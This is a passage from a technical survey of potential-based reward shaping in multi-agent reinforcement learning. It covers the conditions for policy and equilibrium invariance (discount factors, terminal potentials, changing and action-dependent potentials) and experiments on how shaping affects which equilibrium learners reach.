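Neither method has much advantage for this half of the theorem. Summing returns from state s instead of s₀ gives the same shift of −Φᵢ(s) and also works for policies with memory. Devlin and Kudenko show that the potential-based form is sufficient to preserve the equilibria, and Lu and colleagues prove the converse, that this form is necessary if the guarantee is to hold in every game.

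### Why other shaping rewards are not safe in every game

Conversely, if an agent's shaping reward F(s, s′) is not potential-based, there is a game in which it changes the agent's equilibrium policy. Lu and colleagues show this by adapting Ng and colleagues' single-agent proof and building a three-state game.

From s₁, agent 1 can move to s₃ directly or through s₂. Once the game reaches s₃, it stays there. Other agents may be present, but their actions affect neither the state nor agent 1's reward. We assume that the shaping reward for staying in s₃ is zero. This loses no generality when γ is less than 1, because subtracting a constant from every shaping reward is itself a potential-based change.

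Let Δ be the additional shaping reward that agent 1 collects by taking the detour:

Δ = F(s₁, s₂) + γF(s₂, s₃) − F(s₁, s₃)

If Δ were zero for every choice of s₁ and s₂, rearranging the equation would give F(s₁, s₂) = γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), with Φ(s) = −F(s, s₃), so F would be potential-based. Therefore, if F is not potential-based, Δ must be nonzero for some pair of states, and Lu and colleagues build their game around that pair.

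They set the base reward for the direct move at Δ/2 and every other base reward at zero. If Δ is positive, the direct route is better by Δ/2 without shaping, but shaping favours the detour by Δ, which makes the detour better by Δ/2. If Δ is negative, agent 1 switches from the detour to the direct route. For example, suppose the only shaping reward is a bonus of 2 for moving from s₁ to s₂. Then Δ = 2, and the direct move has a base reward of 1. Without shaping, agent 1 gets 1 from the direct route and 0 from the detour. With shaping, it still gets 1 from the direct route but gets 2 from the detour.

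The proof constructs a game for a given shaping reward, so it does not imply that such a reward changes the equilibria of every game. If the direct move had a base reward of 5, the same bonus would do no harm. In the one-step crate game, a bonus of 2 for each robot that chooses the heavy crate preserves both pure equilibria, because a robot whose partner chooses the light crate still earns 5 by choosing it too and only 2 by choosing the heavy one. However, the bonus lowers each robot's probability of choosing the heavy crate in the mixed equilibrium from 1/3 to 1/5. A designer who knows the rewards and transitions can check a particular bonus in this way.

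The construction for the converse is the single-agent counterexample placed inside a game where the other agents play no part, so we learn nothing new about strategic interaction from it.

Sometimes a designer wants to change the equilibria. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the cooperator nothing. Defecting is better for each player whatever the other does. If each player's reward becomes the sum of both payoffs, each earns 6 when both cooperate, 5 when only one does and 2 when neither does. Cooperating is then always better, and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán accepts that this may be the right engineering decision but argues that a designer should report it as a change to the problem, since it does more than speed up the solution.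 Replacing L with G on the beach is the same kind of change.

### Several objectives at once

In many congestion problems, a designer cares about more than one quantity, such as travel time and pollution. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2017) extends the result to rewards with a separate component for each objective. Here a policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another.

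If each objective c has a potential Φ_c, the cancellation applies to each objective separately, and every policy's value on objective c shifts by −Φ_c(s₀). The ranking of policies on each objective therefore stays the same, so the set of Pareto-optimal policies does not change. The same proof applies to the joint policies of several agents.

A designer can also combine the objectives into a single reward and shape that. If the combination is a weighted sum, the shaping can come before or after, because a weighted sum of potential-based shaping rewards is itself potential-based. The order matters if the learner multiplies the components, another method Mannion and colleagues describe. Adding shaping rewards before the multiplication creates products of base and shaping rewards that do not cancel along a path, so the designer should multiply first and shape the result.

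Mannion and colleagues tested a single agent in Deep Sea Treasure, a grid in which a submarine must trade the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. The nearest treasure is worth 1 and takes one move, while the most valuable is worth 124 and takes 19. In one version of the grid, the agent learned all ten Pareto-optimal policies whether it had no shaping, a helpful potential, or a potential that drew it towards a corner far from any treasure. The potentials affected only how quickly it learned. In the original version, it learned only two of the ten in all three conditions, because its weighted-sum method cannot find some kinds of trade-off. Shaping preserved the set of Pareto-optimal policies but did not remove this limitation.

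With several agents, shaping can also change which Pareto-optimal joint policies they find, though they may still find none. Mannion, Duggan and Howley (2017), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Reward Transformations in Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, report that agents learning from G in a two-objective beach problem reached none of its 19 Pareto-optimal outcomes, with or without potential-based shaping.

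### Convergence, speed and the choice of equilibrium

The theorem compares exact expected returns. An agent that knew these would behave the same way with or without shaping, but a learner has only estimates of them. Suppose robot 1 in the two-step crate game starts with every entry in its table at zero and a learning rate of 0.1. The first time it misses its partner, it raises its estimate for the crate it chose by 0.1 × 16 = 1.6. If the robots had met at the heavy crate, it would have lowered the estimate by 0.2. The second-step penalty for being apart affects the first-step estimate only in later rounds. Until then, robot 1 has reason to repeat a bad choice.

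*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* describes a similar effect in a grid with lava, where the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. When the agent is halfway to the goal, the best step forward earns a shaping reward of 0.12. A step into the lava earns 0.5, because it ends the episode and the potential jumps from −0.5 to zero. The discounted shaping total is the same whether an episode ends in the lava or at the goal, so the agent can learn to avoid the lava only from the base reward.

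The guarantee therefore does not limit how long learning takes. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow a single agent's learning arbitrarily. If that agent meets the convergence conditions of Q-learning, delay is the worst outcome. In a game, other agents may adapt to one agent's early mistakes, and they may all then settle on an equilibrium they would otherwise have avoided.

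The theorem also does not guarantee that the agents will converge. Devlin and Kudenko state that convergence depends on the learning algorithm and lies outside their proof. Later accounts are sometimes less careful. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats the argument for Nash equilibria and concludes that the equilibrium will remain "stable and unchanged". The proof supports "unchanged", but it does not support "stable" if that means learning agents will stay at the equilibrium or return to it after a disturbance.

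The theorem holds for every potential, so it gives a designer no basis for choosing one. Lu and colleagues suggest using an approximation of each state's value as the potential, as in the single-agent case, except that the value is now Vᵢ, the state's value to agent i at equilibrium. If the approximation were perfect, the expected shaped reward for a single step would equal the full value of an action, and the agent would not have to look further ahead. A state has only one optimal value for a single agent, but in a game its value may depend on which equilibrium the agents will play. The start of the two-step crate game is worth 9 to each robot if both will choose the heavy crate and 4.5 if both will choose the light one. In a longer game, the same ambiguity affects intermediate states, so the designer has to decide which equilibrium the potential should describe.

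## The conditions under which the guarantee holds

Potential-based shaping leaves an agent's best choices unchanged because it adds each state's potential to the agent's reward on arrival and subtracts it on departure. The two amounts must cancel exactly. They do not cancel if the designer and the learner use different discount factors, if an episode ends before the potential is subtracted, or if the potential changes between arrival and departure. A potential that depends on actions as well as states needs a further correction, which one published method omitted.

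### The learner's own discount factor

Suppose that an agent discounts later rewards by γ, but the designer computes the shaping reward with a different factor g, as gΦ(s′) − Φ(s). On arriving in a state, the agent receives g times the state's potential. One step later it pays the whole potential, which at the time of arrival is worth γ times that amount. The agent therefore keeps (g − γ)Φ(s) for every state it visits after the first, and its shaping rewards add up to

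−Φ(s₀) + (g − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The second part depends on which states the agent visits. If g is larger than γ, the agent gains by spending time in states with high potentials, and if g is smaller, it gains by avoiding them.

For example, suppose γ is 0.95, g is 1, and the agent can move from a start with a potential of 0 to a state with a potential of 10 and stay there forever. It earns a shaping reward of 10 on entering and nothing afterwards, so shaping raises its return by 10. With g = 0.95, it would earn 9.5 on entering and lose 0.5 on every later step, and the discounted losses would total 9.5, cancelling the gain. The mismatch can therefore make the agent choose this move over an alternative whose base return is higher by any amount less than 10. If the agents in a game have different discount factors, each agent's shaping reward must use that agent's own factor.

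In *SAT-MARL*, Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) trained up to eight agents to carry items through a simulated factory, with a discount factor of 1 in the shaping reward and 0.95 in most of the learners. They used 1 for both in one further scenario, and concluded from the results that the mismatch had a negligible effect in their case. This is weak evidence about whether the factors need to match, because they left out the base reward and rewarded the agents only with potential differences. With matching factors and a final potential of zero, every policy in such a game has the same return, so there is no original task for the shaping to preserve.

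### The end of an episode

An agent never leaves the last state of an episode, so after N steps it keeps γᴺΦ(s_N), and its actions affect which state comes last. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals. The first has a base reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no base reward and a potential of 1,000. From a neighbouring state with a potential of zero, the shaped reward is 100 + 10γ for entering the first goal and 1,000γ for entering the second. The agent therefore prefers the worthless goal whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

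Earlier versions of the condition did not prevent this. Ng and colleagues restricted the shaping rewards for leaving a goal state, but an episode that stops at the goal never uses them. Grześ proposed in a 2010 doctoral thesis that the shaping reward for the final step be set to zero. The agent then keeps the potential of the second-to-last state, so the same problem occurs if the state just before the worthless goal has a potential of 1,000. Setting the potential of the final state to zero solves the problem, because the last shaping reward is then −Φ(s_{N−1}), which cancels the potential the agent would otherwise keep.

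Giving all the final states the same non-zero potential C preserves the guarantee only without discounting. If γ is less than 1, the agent keeps γᴺC, which moves towards zero as the episode gets longer, so a positive C gives it a reason to finish early and a negative C a reason to delay. The zero-potential condition also covers any state in which the program stops an episode, for example after a fixed number of steps. As Grześ points out, that state needs a potential of zero when the episode stops there, but may keep its usual potential in episodes where the agent passes through it.

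With several agents, a non-zero final potential can change the equilibria. Grześ shows this with a two-step coordination game. Agent 1 first chooses between a safe branch and a risky one. On the safe branch, both agents receive 9 at the second step. On the risky branch, each agent picks a or b, and both receive 10 if their choices match and −10 if they differ. Differing choices are never an equilibrium outcome, because either agent could do better by matching the other.

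Now suppose the state the agents reach by picking different letters has a potential of 30, every other state has a potential of zero, and the game ends after the second step. With γ = 0.9, picking different letters is worth −10 + 0.9 × 30 = 17 to each agent, more than either of the other outcomes. Picking different letters is now an equilibrium, and none of the original pure equilibria remains. Any potential above about 22.2 for that state has the same effect.

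The designer can repair the game by setting the final potential to zero or by adding one more step. Devlin and colleagues prefer the extra step in their beach experiments. At the end of each episode, whatever action it chooses, every agent moves to an absorbing state, which it cannot leave. The move has no base reward, and its shaping reward is 0 − Φ(s), where s is the state the agent leaves. In the coordination game, this step gives each mismatched agent a shaping reward of −30, which is discounted to −27 one step earlier, so mismatching is again worth −10.

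### A single choice of resource

The two repairs have the same effect on returns but affect learning differently, most of all for an agent that makes one choice and then stops. Suppose an agent chooses a section of the beach, and the designer wants to steer it towards one of them. If the sections are final states with a potential of zero, the shaping reward is the same for every section, so it cannot steer the agent towards the recommended one. With the extra step, the agent first receives a bonus for choosing the recommended section and loses it afterwards.

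Suppose the recommended section has a potential of 10, everything else has a potential of zero, and γ = 0.9. Entering the section adds 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 to the agent's reward. The last step subtracts 10, which discounts to 9 at the time of the choice, so the net effect on the return is zero. The same holds for any potential Φ, since the agent gains γΦ on entering and loses Φ on leaving, which discounts to γΦ. A state potential therefore cannot change the return from a one-shot choice, and it can influence the agent only while the agent is still learning about the final deduction.

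How long this takes depends on the learning rate. Suppose the agent's estimates start at zero, its learning rate is 0.1, and it has one way to leave the section. After n visits, its estimate for leaving is −10(1 − 0.9ⁿ), so the apparent bonus on the next visit is 9 × 0.9ⁿ. This is 9 on the first visit, 3.1 on the eleventh and 0.4 on the thirty-first. Shaping contributes n × 0.9ⁿ to the agent's estimate for choosing the section. This contribution rises to about 3.5 after nine or ten visits and falls below 0.1 after 61. At its peak, it exceeds the value of the best section on the 100-agent beach, which is 2.2. For a few dozen visits, the agent may choose the section because of the bonus, and the other agents may learn to stay away, which may give the first agent a good reason to remain once the bonus has faded.

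An unshaped agent would behave in the same way if its initial estimate for leaving the section were 10. Wiewiora (2003) proved the general result for tabular Q-learning in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization Are Equivalent*. Shaping an agent whose Q-table entries all start at zero has the same effect as starting each entry Q(s, a) at Φ(s) without shaping. After the same experience, the two tables differ by Φ(s) in every entry for state s, so the differences between the actions' values are the same in both tables.

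Bahrpeyma notes that the two agents behave identically only if adding a constant to every action's value does not change how they choose actions. Picking the action with the highest estimated value meets this requirement, with or without occasional random exploration. Choosing actions with probability proportional to their estimated values does not, because estimates of 4 and 2 would give the first action a probability of 2/3, but lowering both by 1 would raise this to 3/4.

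To learn that the bonus and the charge cancel, the agent also needs separate table entries for the choice and the last step. In the algorithm that Devlin and colleagues give for the beach problem, the agent senses only its current section. If it starts at a hotel on one section and decides to stay there, it uses the same table entries for its choice and for the move to the absorbing state. Any charge for leaving that section then also lowers the estimates that guide the choice. The bonus and the charge still cancel in the true returns, but the agent's estimates mix two situations that have different values.

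### Potentials that change during learning

A designer may want to revise the potential as training proceeds, perhaps because a program is learning it from data. The original proofs assume a fixed potential, and some researchers had thought that the potential must settle before the agent can. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that it need not settle at all, provided that each state's score is fixed for the length of a visit at the moment of entry. If the agent entered state s at time t and enters the next state s′ at time t′, the shaping reward is

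F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

The timing matters, as an example with γ = 0.9 shows. Suppose an agent enters a state whose score is 10 and receives 0.9 × 10 = 9 for arriving. The designer then lowers the score to 4 before the agent leaves. If the agent loses the new score on leaving, the deduction is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 at the time of arrival, so the agent keeps 5.4. If it instead loses the score the state had on entry, the deduction is worth 9 and cancels the reward.

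With this rule, each state's two terms cancel along a path as they do for a fixed potential, however much the designer changes the scores in between. If the scores stay within fixed bounds and the final score is zero, the shaped return is therefore

U − Φ(s₀, t₀)

where U is the return without shaping. Counting instead from a later state s that the agent entered at time t, the value of every action there falls by the same amount, Φ(s, t), so best responses and equilibria stay the same, as with a fixed potential.

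The rule lets the designer set the scores by any method, including from information the agent cannot see. Bahrpeyma is cautious about scores that depend on the learner's own estimates or current policy, because the shaped problem is then a Markov decision process only if the state also includes those quantities. The scores still cancel along a path if the state omits these quantities, but the agent's estimates may then be misleading. Suppose the agent tried one action in a state when the score on entry was 40, and another when it was 10. Its estimate for the first action is then 40 too low and its estimate for the second only 10 too low, so the second looks 30 better relative to the first than it should. Further visits can average out such differences if the scores fluctuate at random, but the differences could last longer if the scores steadily rise or fall.

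Devlin and Kudenko tested the result on a single agent in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. The base reward was −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal. One group of agents received a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time they entered a square. For another group, the potential was a random number between 0 and the square's distance from the goal, so it tended to draw them away from the goal. Neither potential settled. The experiment ran for 1,000 episodes and was repeated 100 times.

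All the groups learned the 41-step route, although both shaped groups took longer than the unshaped one. The uniform random potential was the worst of the three conditions because its shaping rewards had a standard deviation of about 20, compared with a penalty of 1 per step, so the agents had to average out a lot of noise. The misleading potential did less harm because the correct route leads away from the goal in parts of the maze. The paper appeared before Grześ's analysis and does not give the uniform potential's value at the goal. With a single goal and no discounting, however, a random value there adds the same amount on average to every route that reaches the goal. The same random potentials also left the equilibria of a two-agent coordination game unchanged.

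Unlike a fixed potential, a changing potential does not have the same effect as a set of initial estimates. Suppose the score of the next state has risen from 0 to 10 since learning began. With a learning rate of 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the shaped agent raises its estimate for the action it has just taken by an extra 0.1 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.9. An agent that used the original scores as initial estimates would not make this adjustment. Only one action's estimate changes, so the two agents may rank their actions differently. Devlin and Kudenko show that this difference is temporary for a single agent that meets the usual convergence conditions. In a game, it may lead the agents to a different equilibrium. A designer can therefore use a changing potential to keep influencing exploration after learning has started, which is not possible with initial estimates.

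### Potentials that score actions

Some advice concerns what to do rather than where to be, such as "stay in this lane unless it is congested". Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended shaping to potentials on pairs of states and actions. In their look-ahead version, the shaping reward also depends on a′, the agent's next action:

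F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

When the potential depends on the action as well as the state, the potentials still cancel along a path, but the term left at the start, −Φ(s, a), differs between actions. Suppose that staying in a lane is worth 5 and changing lanes is worth 4. The designer correctly favours staying and gives it a potential of 3, with 0 for changing. After shaping, the true values are 2 for staying and 4 for changing, so an agent that picks the action with the higher value learns to change lanes, even though staying is better.

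To prevent this, the agent must add the potential back when it chooses an action, picking the one with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a). It then compares 2 + 3 with 4 + 0 and stays in the lane. The same rule makes the agent follow the designer's advice at the start, when both estimates are zero and it compares 3 with 0. As it learns, its estimates come to offset the potential, and the bias disappears.

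Potentials that depend on actions leave the value of a one-shot choice unchanged, provided the agent adds the potential back when it chooses. If the potential for choosing a section is 10 and the episode then ends, the agent's estimate moves from 0 towards L − 10, where L is the section's local reward. The sum of the estimate and the potential therefore starts at 10 and moves towards L. The designer needs no absorbing state, but in a game every agent that receives this kind of shaping must choose by this sum. Otherwise shaping may change its preferences, and therefore its best responses.

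### The dispute over changing action potentials

Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, used potentials that depend on the action and change during learning, so that an expert could state advice directly as a reward, such as +1 for every move to the right. Their method trains a second table of values, Φ, on the negative of the expert's reward while the agent learns its main task, and uses the table's current entries as the potentials. Once the table has settled, the shaping reward equals the expert's reward on average.

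Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the remaining term is Φ₀(s, a), the potential at the start of learning. If every entry of Φ started at zero, there would be nothing to add back, and the agent could choose actions in the ordinary way. They tested the method on a 20 by 20 grid, with advice to move right or down towards the goal. An agent that received the advice as a plain bonus learned to move in cycles and got worse over time. An agent using their method learned faster than one without advice, and it also balanced a pole on a moving cart better than the alternatives they tried.

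In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found a mistake in the argument. The term that remains in the sum is Φ₀ only for the first action of the whole training run. At any later time t, the agent compares returns from that time onwards, and the remaining term is the current potential, Φₜ(s, a). Starting the table at zero does not remove it. Devlin and Kudenko's result for changing state potentials does not have this problem, because its remaining term is the same for every action in a state.

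The 2015 paper's result on averages suggests why the method could not have been safe for all advice. If the shaping reward ends up equal to the expert's reward on average, an agent that makes no correction is maximizing the base reward plus the expert's reward. Ng and colleagues had already shown that adding a reward of this kind can change the optimal policy.

Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated the failure on a two-by-two grid. Reaching the goal had a reward of 1, γ was 0.3, and a bad expert gave a reward of 1 for moves away from the goal. An agent next to the goal can finish and receive 1. If it moves back and forth between that square and the start, it receives the expert's reward on every second step, which is worth 1 + 0.09 + 0.0081 + …, or about 1.10. In the experiments, agents using the original method did not converge to the optimal route, and more exploration did not help. The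 earlier tests had not exposed the problem because they used only good advice.

Adding the current potential back when choosing actions restores the guarantee. With good advice, however, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice. The potentials start at zero and become more negative as the second table learns from positive advice. The correction uses the latest values, but the agent's estimates still contain shaping rewards based on earlier, less negative ones. The correction is therefore too large and discourages the actions the expert recommends.

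Behboudian and colleagues proposed an alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), that leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns its main table from the base reward only and picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a). The weight ξ falls from 1 to 0 during training, so the advice eventually has no influence. The PIES agent found the optimal route even with the bad expert, and it learned faster with good advice on the larger grid and the cart-pole task. But the researchers chose how quickly to phase out the advice according to its quality. On the small grid, they used 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good advice. A designer who does not know how good the advice is would have to guess how quickly to phase it out.

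*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) accepts the correction and discusses PIES among the most recent methods of this kind. For congestion problems, a state potential with an absorbing state is usually simpler, because choosing a resource puts the agent in a state the designer can score.

### Partial observation and neural networks

An agent in a congestion problem often sees only the resource it is using. The shaping terms still cancel, because the cancellation depends on the states the game passes through and not on what the agent observes. The designer can therefore compute potentials from the loads on all the sections of a beach, even if each agent senses only its own section. The drawback is that the same move from the same section will then bring different shaping rewards at different times, for reasons the agent cannot see. Bahrpeyma adds that if an agent maintains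 a belief about the hidden state, a fixed potential over beliefs counts as an ordinary fixed potential on a larger state space.

Planning under partial observation can require a non-zero final potential. A planner that looks a fixed number of steps ahead ignores rewards beyond that horizon, and the potential of the last state can serve as an estimate of them. Grześ discusses work from 2016 by Eck, Soh, Devlin and Kudenko, who proved that the guarantee then holds only in the limit as the horizon grows. Setting the last potential to zero would restore the guarantee at any horizon, but the planner would lose this estimate.

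When agents use neural networks, the theorem still applies to the true returns, but a network may not learn them accurately. Ritz and colleagues point out that deep Q-networks, which use a neural network in place of the Q-learning table, have no proven guarantee of reaching an optimal policy even without shaping. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that shaping is equivalent to choosing initial values in such networks, since the proof of that equivalence relies on a table in which each entry changes separately.

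Many of these learners store past transitions and train on them repeatedly. If the potential has changed since a transition was stored, the designer has to decide which version to use. Bahrpeyma shows that the shaping terms no longer cancel if the potential added on arriving at a state is updated but the potential subtracted on leaving it is not. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a state's potential was recorded as 10 but is now 14. After discounting, the agent gains 12.6 for arriving and loses only 9 for leaving, so it receives a false net reward of 3.6.

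Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, avoid this mismatch. A vision language model compares pairs of images by how close they seem to a goal, and a network learns a potential from these comparisons. Whenever the potential changes, their program recomputes the whole shaping reward for every stored transition. The stored rewards then all follow the same potential and cancel as they would for a fixed one, although the learner's estimates still have to adjust to the new values. Müller and Kudenko cite the 2012 proof for changing potentials, but the procedure in that proof keeps each state's potential as it was when the agent entered the state.

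Final states also have a potential of zero, and all other potentials are below 0.9, while the goal has a reward of 1. On the step into the goal, shaping subtracts the potential of the state the agent leaves, so the shaped reward for finishing stays above 0.1. If the state next to the goal had a potential of 3, the shaped reward for the final step would be −2. The optimal policy would be the same, but a learner that had not yet credited the earlier bonuses to the actions that earned them might avoid the goal.

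*APF+* (2025), a method for high-dimensional games, likewise trains a network to produce the potential from data collected during learning. Its theoretical basis is Ng and colleagues' framework, but their theorem covers only a fixed potential. If the network keeps changing the potential while the agent learns, the timing rule for changing potentials must also hold.

Other recent work uses the shaping formula but leaves the reward unchanged. *PGPO* (2026) trains language-model agents on tasks that take several turns. It estimates a potential for each state from groups of attempts and turns the difference between successive potentials into an advantage signal. This signal measures how much better an action was than expected and affects how strongly training reinforces that action. The theorem for potential-based shaping applies to rewards added to the base reward, so this kind of method needs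 a separate proof that it preserves the optimal policy.

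## How shaping changes which equilibrium the agents learn

Shaping that meets these conditions leaves every agent's best responses unchanged, but each agent still has to find them by trial and error while the others are learning too. Adding a fixed potential has the same effect on a Q-learner as changing its starting estimates. In a game with several equilibria, those estimates can determine which one the agents reach.

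### Shaping as a set of starting estimates

Wiewiora's proof compares two Q-learners that go through the same experiences. The first receives shaping rewards. The second receives none, but each entry in its table starts higher than the first learner's by the potential of the state:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Φ(s)

The proof shows by induction that this relation survives every update. Suppose that it has held so far, and that both learners now take action a in state s, receive r and arrive in s′. The shaped learner corrects its entry by α times

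r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The unshaped learner corrects its entry by α times

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, it can be moved outside the maximum, which makes the two expressions equal. Both entries therefore change by the same amount and remain Φ(s) apart. This gap is the same for every action in a state, so two learners that choose by the differences between their own estimates will have the same probability of choosing a given action.

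Devlin and Kudenko extended the proof to several learners in 2011. An independent learner updates its table using only the states, its own action and its own reward, so the other agents affect which experiences it has but not how it learns from them. If an agent receives shaping in one version of a game and starts with the higher estimates instead in another, then after the same history every agent chooses its next action with the same probabilities in both versions. The next joint action and state are therefore equally likely in both, and by repeating the argument, so is every possible course of learning. This means the designer could produce any effect that a fixed potential has on the group by changing the starting estimates instead.

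An agent's starting table can reproduce the shaping only if it has separate entries for all the states that the potential distinguishes. If an agent on the beach senses only its own section, but its potential depends on the loads on all sections, no starting table can reproduce the shaping.

The equivalence also fails if the potential changes during learning, because the starting estimates contain only the original scores. If the score of s′ was Φ₀(s′) at the start and is Φₜ(s′) when the learners first arrive there, the gap between their entries for the action they took becomes

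Φ₀(s) − αγ[Φₜ(s′) − Φ₀(s′)]

The gap is still Φ₀(s) for every other action in s, so the two learners may now rank the actions differently. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) consider resetting the unshaped learner's table whenever the potential changes, but this would erase everything it had learned.

### How a bias in one agent can move the group

In the crate game, the heavy crate is the better choice for a robot only when its partner goes there more than a third of the time. Suppose shaping has made robot 1 go to the heavy crate 80 per cent of the time, while robot 2, which receives no shaping, goes there 20 per cent of the time. Robot 2 can expect 8 from the heavy crate and 1 from the light one, so it has a strong reason to choose the heavy crate more often. Robot 1 can expect 2 from the heavy crate and 4 from the light one, so it has a weaker reason to choose the light crate more often.

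In a simplified model, each robot adjusts its probability at a rate proportional to the difference between these payoffs. Robot 2's probability at first changes three and a half times as fast as robot 1's. Robot 2 soon goes to the heavy crate more than a third of the time, and from then on robot 1 also does better there. Both robots settle on the heavy crate, even though only one received shaping.

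Under this rule, the robots settle on the heavy crate from any starting point where their probabilities add up to more than 2/3. This set of starting points is called the equilibrium's basin of attraction. If both robots had started at 20 per cent, they would have settled on the light crate. The outcome also depends on how quickly each robot learns. If robot 2 learned less than about a twelfth as fast as robot 1, robot 1 would give up on the heavy crate too soon, and both would end up at the light one.

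Devlin and Kudenko describe the same process in general terms. A shaped agent chooses different actions, which lead to different states, so the other agents gain different experience and learn different policies.

### Two experiments with a coordination game

Devlin and Kudenko tested this in 2011 on a two-agent game devised by Boutilier. It has the same structure as Grześ's later example: agent 1 chooses a safe branch or a risky one, where both agents do well only if they pick the same letter. The experiment used the following potentials, along with a set of plain bonuses that were not potential-based:

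| State | How the agents reach it | Payoff | Good potential | Bad potential | Plain bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | Start | – | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| s₂ | Agent 1 chooses the risky branch | – | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| s₃ | Agent 1 chooses the safe branch | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s₄ | The agents match after s₂ | 10 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| s₅ | The agents differ after s₂ | −10 | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| s₆ | Any choices after s₃ | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

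Taking the safe branch is an equilibrium, and so is taking the risky branch and matching on either letter, but mismatching is not. The best equilibrium is hard to find. For agent 1, the risky branch is better than a guaranteed payoff of 9 only if agent 2 picks the matching letter more than 95 per cent of the time, and agents that have just started learning match only about half the time.

All the agents used Q-learning with γ = 1. Devlin and Kudenko ran each condition 100 times, with 100,000 episodes per run. Unshaped agents reached the best equilibrium 72 per cent of the time and otherwise chose the safe branch. Agents with the good potential always reached the best equilibrium, while those with the bad potential always chose the safe branch. The bad potential was meant to encourage mismatching, but none of the agents with potential-based shaping settled on mismatching.

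The shaping rewards may explain why the good potential helped. Suppose the agents receive the payoff on entering s₄, s₅ or s₆, and have not yet learned that the state's potential is deducted when they leave. With the good potential, matching then appears to be worth 20 in total, mismatching −15 and the safe branch 4. The risky branch therefore looks better to agent 1 once agent 2 matches more than 54 per cent of the time. By the time the agents have learned about the deduction, they may almost always match, in which case the risky branch is better even without shaping.

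With the bad potential, the corresponding values are 5, 0 and 4. Matching appears only 5 better than mismatching, compared with 20 without shaping, so the agents have little reason to learn to match. Once they discover that leaving s₅ reduces their reward by 15, the risky branch looks much worse, and agent 1 has good reason to avoid it.

Both potentials made learning faster. Agents with the bad potential settled after about 10,000 episodes, while unshaped agents took 29,000. After 2,000 episodes, agents with the good potential were more likely to reach the best equilibrium than the unshaped agents were at any point. Since even the bad potential sped up learning, quick convergence is not evidence that a potential is good.

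The agents with plain bonuses learned to mismatch, which is not an equilibrium of the original game. The bonus of 30 outweighed the loss of 10, so mismatching on the second step was worth 20 and matching only 10. With a smaller plain bonus of 15, mismatching would have been worth only 5, and matching would still have been better.

In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko repeated the experiment, but each agent drew a new random potential for a state every time it entered that state. In one condition, all potentials were between 0 and 50. In the other, s₅ had a potential between 35 and 50 and every other state had one between 0 and 15, which favoured mismatching. Unshaped agents reached the best equilibrium less than 10 per cent of the time, and both groups of shaped agents reached it more often. Again, no group settled on mismatching.

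The unshaped agents' results in the two experiments are not directly comparable. The safe branch now paid 5 instead of 9, so agent 1 needed agent 2 to match only 75 per cent of the time, which should have made the best equilibrium easier to reach. But each run lasted only 500 episodes, with a learning rate of 0.5 and γ = 0.99. Exploration started at 30 per cent and shrank by 1 per cent of its value after every episode. If agent 1 comes to prefer the safe branch early, and half of its random choices are for the risky branch, it will explore the risky branch only about 15 times per run, which gives the agents little chance to learn to match.

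The uniform random scores contained no information about the game, so they probably helped by keeping agent 1's estimates noisy, which made it return to the risky branch more often. If so, an unshaped agent that explored for longer might have done equally well, but the experiment did not include one. The 2012 result is good evidence that shaping can change which equilibrium agents reach, but it is much weaker evidence than the 2011 result that a designer can steer them towards the right one.

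### Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008), in *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used shaping to steer learners in a repeated game. Each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator nothing. The state is the pair of actions from the previous round, so players can respond to a defection, which can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium.

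Babes and colleagues checked which of the sixteen deterministic strategies with this memory are a best response to themselves after every possible previous round, a requirement known as subgame perfection. Three strategies met this requirement: always defecting, never cooperating again after a defection, and Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same choice last time and otherwise defects. Pavlov earned by far the most on average because two Pavlov players return to cooperation soon after an accidental defection.

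The shaping potential of each state was its value to a Pavlov player facing another Pavlov player. With γ = 0.9 and no exploration, a state in which the players have just made the same choice is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. If their choices differed, both defect once and then cooperate, so the state is worth 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28.

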